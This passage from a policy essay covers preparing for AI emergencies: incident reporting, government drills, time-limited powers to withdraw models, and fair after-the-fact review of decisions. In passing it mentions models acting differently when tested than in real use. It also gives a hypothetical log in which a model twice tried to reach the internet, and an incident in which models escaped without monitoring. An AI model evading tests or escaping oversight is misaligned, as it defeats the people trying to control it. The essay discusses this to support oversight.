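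Companies may be reluctant to send such reports, because a frank account of what engineers knew could help someone sue or prosecute them. The EU code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the American task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software and is a weak source for government policy. The idea is still worth considering, but the protection would have to be narrow. Barring regulators from using the report itself as evidence would encourage candour, but immunity for everything in the report would let a negligent company escape punishment by confessing.

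Even when a company reports promptly and candidly, the government still has to act on the report. If the engineer in the example calls at 2.05 a.m. and the duty officer sets the report aside until Monday, the response has failed even though the company did its duty.

### What exercises can show

A government can find such failures by holding an exercise. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary emergency, usually in one room. This is a cheap way to learn that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that a lawyer doubts whether an order would be legal. In *Train as you fight*, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky (2026) argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises as well as response plans, so that they find their blind spots before an attack exposes them.

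The first AI incident exercise run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft building in Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that it was meant to test the participants' procedures and find better ways to share information. The exercise covered incidents that threaten an AI system, the information on it or other systems it runs. A model that breaks into an unrelated company is a different kind of emergency, because the AI system is the source of the danger rather than the target.

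Company crisis exercises, such as those that Axios reported on 9 October 2026, can show whether engineers know which manager is allowed to stop a model, but a company can't test by itself whether the government would respond. A tabletop exercise also can't establish that a shutdown command would work. Even a technical drill may not establish that, because Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

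Officials also learn to order a shutdown every time if the danger in their exercises is always real. Suppose a government runs ten drills, five with a dangerous model and five with a false alarm. Anna orders a shutdown in all ten. Ben stops four of the five dangerous models and orders one needless shutdown. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm and a needless shutdown costs $50 million, Anna looks much better, because her five needless shutdowns cost $250 million while Ben's one missed model and one needless shutdown cost $1.05 billion.

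But the verdict depends on how common real emergencies are. If only one of 100 alarms is real, Anna orders 99 needless shutdowns, at a cost of $4.95 billion. If Ben makes errors at the same rate as in the drills, his needless shutdowns cost $990 million and his missed emergencies cost an average of $200 million, a total of $1.19 billion. An exercise can measure how often each official makes each kind of mistake, but the proportion of alarms that will be real has to come from past records or a forecast.

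### Measures that an inspector could check

Several parts of a government's readiness can be timed or counted, much as the 7-1-7 target times the response to an outbreak.

| Measure | How to check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from the first sign of an incident to a call to the government | Company logs from minor incidents and surprise drills | It leaves out incidents that nobody notices |
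| Hours from the call to a decision by the official in charge | Unannounced drills at night, including false alarms | It rewards haste unless the inspector also counts needless orders |
| Share of recommendations from exercises completed on time | An outside review of the changes made | Agencies may do the easy ones first |
| Share of reported software flaws fixed within a set time | Public records and tests of the repaired software | It may count a trivial flaw the same as a serious one |

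The last measure matters because AI systems now find software flaws in very large numbers, and each one is an opportunity for attackers until somebody fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. A review by the security company VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The share marked as fixed is

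217 / (217 + 4,866) = 217 / 5,083 ≈ 4.3%.

The low share of fixes suggests that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. It doesn't show that maintainers ignore the other 96% of reports, because some flaws may have reached them only days before the count. If 2,000 of the flaws were more than 90 days old and all 217 fixes were among them, the share fixed among those older flaws would be about 11%, which is still low but more than twice the overall share.

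The figure also falls when Anthropic gets better at finding flaws. If Anthropic reported another 1,000 flaws tomorrow, the share would drop to 3.6%, although the software would be no less safe and its maintainers would know more about it. The figure could also be too low because a maintainer may repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports may be duplicates or harmless. But a flaw marked as fixed is still dangerous on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the update.

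Above all, 4.3% does not measure any government's performance, because the maintainers are outside government control and include volunteers in many countries. In systems that the British government does control, two pilot projects used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, according to the Cabinet Office. That is encouraging, but the Cabinet Office did not say how many weaknesses remained. The share fixed would be over 90% if the pilots found 1,100 weaknesses, but about 10% if they found 10,000.

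A better measure would be the share of affected computers that have the repair, counting only serious flaws reported at least 90 days earlier. A government could publish this figure for its own systems without naming the flaws that remain. It could also use the figure to decide where to spend money. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, paying more people to write and test repairs will protect the public better than paying for another tool that finds flaws.

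### Abuse of emergency powers

The strongest objection to giving governments more power in an AI emergency is that they may misuse it. An official could call a model dangerous to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help one of its competitors. Critics have a reason to worry about the June order, because the director of the NSA both sets the secret standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody outside can catch the director's mistakes, and objects that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

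Such powers could also harm innovation, because companies may invest less if an official can withdraw their main product overnight. The public also loses any benefits of a model while it is withdrawn.

But withholding emergency powers would not remove these dangers. In June, the United States had no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Officials who believe they face an emergency will probably look for any law they can use, and an improvised power is likely to have fewer safeguards against abuse than one a legislature designed for emergencies. CNAS adds that poor preparation can hurt innovation. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for decades, and an AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction.

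The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Their review would take time, which is acceptable before a planned release but not in an emergency, when the official could act first and face the review immediately afterwards.

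Emergency orders to withdraw an AI model would be safer with a short time limit. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its users $10 million a day and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the danger is real. An order lasting 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were unavailable, would cost $190 million and be worth making only if the chance of danger exceeded 19%. A three-day order would cost $30 million, so the chance would only have to exceed 3%, provided that three days were enough to prevent the harm or gather evidence for an extension. A short limit, with a judge's approval required for any extension, would let honest officials act on weaker evidence and reduce the damage an official with a grudge could do.

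## Judging preparation after the event

An official who must decide on a Friday night whether to withdraw an AI model does not know whether it is dangerous, but the people who later judge her decision will. If she withdraws the model and nothing happens, many of them will think she panicked. If she waits and people die, many will think anyone could have seen the danger.

Two errors can distort judgments of preparation made after the event. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a reasonable gamble because it failed, and it can affect even a judge who knows exactly what the odds were.

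### What people think they would have known

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the result. Each group read a different result, so three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the account.

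| Result | Average probability from students who did not know the result | Average probability from students told that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true result) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four stories. In every one, students gave a result a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Students told that the British won also gave much more weight to the caution British officers had learned after sharp defeats than students told that the Gurkhas won did.

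Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. The average difference fell only to 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who did not know the result, the difference was 8.7 points. A reviewer who sincerely promises to ignore the outcome may therefore fail to do so.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Most of Fischhoff's groups had only about 20 people, so 10.8 points is not a reliable estimate of the size of the bias.

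### Good decisions with bad results

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told people the odds the decision-maker faced in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a surgeon decided to operate on a patient with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and probably lengthen his life, but it had an 8% chance of killing him. Twenty American students rated the quality of the surgeon's thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

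Across seven pairs of medical cases that differed only in the result, success raised the average rating of the decision by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not and one was unsure, but those seven had shown the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) is a replication of this experiment with 692 participants.

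The bias also appeared when people learned how a rejected option would have turned out. In another experiment, a man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the $200 at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. A minister who turns down an expensive safeguard can likewise expect to be judged partly by whether it turns out to have been needed.

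It is not always a mistake to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a clue when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose one agency in five is careless, and that careless agencies have a 10% chance of a disaster each year while careful ones have a 2% chance. After a disaster, the chance that the agency was careless rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 56%.

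That is a good reason to investigate. But once investigators have established exactly what the agency knew and did, they can learn nothing more from the disaster about how careful the agency was.

### What voters reward

Governments may neglect preparation if voters judge them mainly by what they do after a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every American county. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

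Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over the longer run. The government still spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness. The $15 is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, so an extra dollar might have prevented less damage.

Many American voters say they favor disaster prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Ballot measures to pay for prevention passed as often as other measures.

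Both findings could be right. The survey told people about prevention, but voters who have never heard of a new flood barrier cannot reward anyone for it. Politicians also seem to misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. If the main problem is that voters don't know about prevention, a government that publicised its AI drills and the faults it had fixed might get some credit for them before an emergency.

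### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers knew this would cause errors, but not how many would be serious or whether failures would spread from one system to another.

American government and industry spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000). Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. In February 1999 a US Senate committee warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that most affected industries had started too late. That September it was particularly worried about several foreign countries, including China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt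 U.S., Study Finds*. There was little disruption anywhere in January 2000, and the committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000).

The economist John Quiggin thinks there was never much of a Y2K crisis to avert. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that organisations should have protected their critical systems and repaired others only if they failed. Hindsight bias can't easily explain his view, because he published his doubts in September 1999. By then many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. A consultancy had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin says that because nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

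That estimate was less reassuring than it sounds. If failures occur independently and the expected number is 3, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. Seeing no critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with an expected number as high as 3 that year, and about 3 × 65/35 ≈ 6 in 2000. Six critical failures would not have ended civilisation, but they could have done serious harm if one had been at a chemical plant.

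Martyn Thomas, who led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, defends the repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that engineers found in time, including one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Others were not fixed in time. Software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas had a professional interest in the work, but these are specific faults that others can check.

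### Why a quiet result settles so little

Successful prevention looks like a false alarm because both end with nothing happening. Take a judge who thinks it equally likely that a threat was serious or imaginary. If it was serious, thorough preparation had a 95% chance of preventing any visible harm. After a quiet result, the probability that the threat was imaginary rises only from 50% to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

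The officials who paid for the preparation can't treat the lack of major failures as proof that it worked either. A consultant who sold Y2K repairs in 1999 could say on 1 January 2000 that they had worked, whether the repairs had been vital or useless.

Comparing the outcome with that of someone who did not prepare is much more informative. If a serious threat would have given an unprepared country an 80% chance of visible harm, and that country also saw none, then with a prior of 50% the probability that the threat was imaginary rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%.

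Quiggin uses Italy in this way. Its official Year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy suffered no more than anyone else. But Italy did prepare. By estimates that Thomas quotes, it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how many computers each country had. Late starters also benefited from cheaper repair tools and from corrections suppliers had already made for other customers. Some failures may have gone unrecorded. The Senate committee's chairman said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report theirs, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

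Italy's experience is therefore better evidence for a smaller programme than for none, and the cost-loss rule also favours a smaller one. If checking a system costs $50,000 and its failure would cost $10 million, the check is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 0.5%. If failure would mean a day of handwritten invoices and cost $20,000, the same check is a waste even if failure is certain. Repairing critical systems was proportionate, but much of the other work probably was not.

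Quiggin explains why organisations still made extensive Y2K repairs. Managers who left a system alone could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if it failed, but little thanks for the money saved. If they repaired everything and nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs. Nobody had much reason to investigate afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and produced a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

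### Two swine flu vaccination programmes

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and it had spread from person to person. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population, and Congress provided $135 million for it. When vaccination began in October, the virus had not spread beyond the base. The program reached more than 40 million people before the government stopped it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

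In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review commissioned by the new administration, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for overconfidence in a theory based on little evidence and for failing to plan for reconsidering the decision. They did not blame officials merely because no pandemic came. Experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but Ford did not receive a figure. Assuming a pandemic would have cost $5 billion and the $135 million programme would have prevented half of that, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 5.4% (135/2,500). The experts' disagreement was therefore large enough to change the decision.

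It was reasonable to prepare a vaccine in March but much less reasonable to begin mass vaccination in October. The government could have stockpiled the doses and waited for a second outbreak. Supporters of immediate vaccination reasonably objected that influenza could spread faster than health workers could deliver the doses. But that argument grew weaker as the summer passed without new outbreaks, and officials had no deadline for reconsidering the programme.

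A different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009. In July, British planners used a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. They lowered it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the country eventually recorded 457. Preparation and response cost about £1.2 billion. In an independent review in 2010, Deirdre Hine called the response proportionate and effective, but noted that the government's contract with one of its two vaccine suppliers had no break clause. Without one, the government could not easily cut its order when the forecasts became less severe.

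France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic and vaccinated fewer than six million people. Critics ridiculed the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying so much vaccine and so many masks. In 2020, when France ran short of masks, many people praised her foresight, although neither her decisions in 2009 nor the evidence she had then had changed. Ordering early was defensible because nobody yet knew how severe the virus was, but France would have done better to buy an option to cancel as well.

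### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had accused the company of seeking publicity. GPT-2 is now a standard example of a false alarm about AI.

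OpenAI had little evidence of danger in February and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. But waiting did little harm, since outside researchers could study the smaller models during the roughly nine months they went without the full one, whereas publication was irreversible. OpenAI also learned between stages by working with outside groups that studied possible misuse.

The delay could not have protected anyone for long. In August two recent graduates of Brown University reported that they had built a model of the same size with about $50,000 of computing power. Staging the release was a proportionate, low-effort way to learn, but it would have been a poor defence if the danger had been real. The greater harm may have been to OpenAI's credibility. News reports that the model was "too dangerous to release" made later warnings easier to dismiss, although OpenAI had claimed only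 that it might be.

### What the L'Aquila trial was about

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and engineers and one civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. News coverage worldwide suggested that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) likewise describes the offence as a failure to warn of the earthquake and treats the verdict as a likely case of hindsight bias.

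The prosecutors accused the seven men of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public false reassurance. They did not argue that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. When the men met in the city on 31 March, small tremors had been shaking it for months, and a local technician was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. Before the meeting, the civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large one less likely by releasing energy. Many families traditionally went outdoors after a tremor, and the prosecutors argued that some of the victims stayed inside on the night of the earthquake because the experts had reassured them.

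In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015.

The appeal court separated the scientific assessment from the public reassurance. De Bernardinis's statement was wrong given what was known on 31 March, and it would have been just as wrong if no earthquake had followed. But without the deaths, nobody would have put him on trial. Officials responding to a rumour about an AI model could make the same mistake if they correctly say that nobody can know the model will cause a disaster next week, but then tell people that it is safe.

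### Answering for reasoning or for results

An institution can hold its staff accountable for how they make decisions or for what happens afterwards. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they know before making up their minds that they must explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People tend to agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Accountability for results can make this defensiveness worse, because people may put more money into a failing project to avoid admitting a mistake.

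This research seems to favour judging the process, but in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found advantages to judging either reasoning or accuracy. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be judged on their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters judged on accuracy forecast more accurately than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew with time. Those judged on reasoning were better at sharing knowledge useful to others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and better at sharing knowledge than those judged only on accuracy.

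People who are judged only on process may learn to satisfy the procedure instead of its purpose. For example, a company required to keep a list of risks can comply even if no engineer reads the list. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, call this "mindless conformity" and contrast it with the "reckless deviation" that accountability for results can encourage.

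Tournament forecasters could learn from their results because they received so many. An agency that prepares for an AI catastrophe may never receive a result, but it can create some by running timed, unannounced drills. Its managers could then answer for their drill times and the accuracy of their short-range forecasts, and a reviewer could judge their reasoning about the catastrophe itself.

### How to review a decision fairly

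A reviewer should first establish what the institution knew, using only documents that existed when it made its decision. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could do some of this because planners had left risk registers and exercise reports. This work is much easier if officials keep a decision log that they cannot alter later. The table shows an imaginary log entry by an AI company.

| Field | Entry on 3 March |
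|---|---|
| Decision | Run the new model's hacking tests without live monitoring |
| Chance of an escape | 0.5% to 3% |
| Cost of monitoring | $100,000 and a week's delay |
| Loss that monitoring would prevent | About $10 million |
| Strongest objection | The last model twice tried to reach the internet |
| When to reconsider | If the model scores above 60% on the first set of tests |

If we ignore the delay, these figures give the same 1% threshold as the earlier example of monitoring at OpenAI, so most of the company's own range supported monitoring. A reviewer could criticise this decision on 4 March without waiting to see whether the model escaped. She could also use the log to check whether the company reconsidered when it said it would. The American government failed to arrange such a reconsideration in 1976.

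Since people find it so hard to ignore an outcome they know, at least some reviewers should not be told it. An auditor could give these reviewers the file up to the date of the decision, with the names changed. This would work for most decisions inside a company, but not for a famous disaster. The auditor should also include decisions that led to no incident. As Baron and Hershey observe, governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well, so a reckless official may escape attention until one of her decisions turns out badly.

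The next step is to compare the institution with others that had the same information. If four of five AI companies monitored similar tests, the fifth needs a good explanation for not doing so. But peers may share the same bad incentives. In January 2000 the chairman of a congressional subcommittee defended federal spending on the Year 2000 problem by pointing out that private companies had spent heavily too, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). He thought their boards would not have allowed waste. According to Quiggin, those boards feared blame and lawsuits just as the agencies did, so their spending was weak evidence that the federal spending was justified. Italy was a more useful comparison because Italian managers faced less risk of being sued.

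Finally, the reviewer should count near misses. Suppose a company had 20 in a year, each with a 2% chance of becoming a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster was 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so luck played a large part in a year without one. The 2% is a judgment, so the reviewer should ask several engineers to estimate it separately. As with misuse, she should expect careful companies to find more near misses. The Hugging Face incident should be counted as a near miss, and the reviewer should judge the missing monitoring by both the harm the escaped models did and the harm they could have done.
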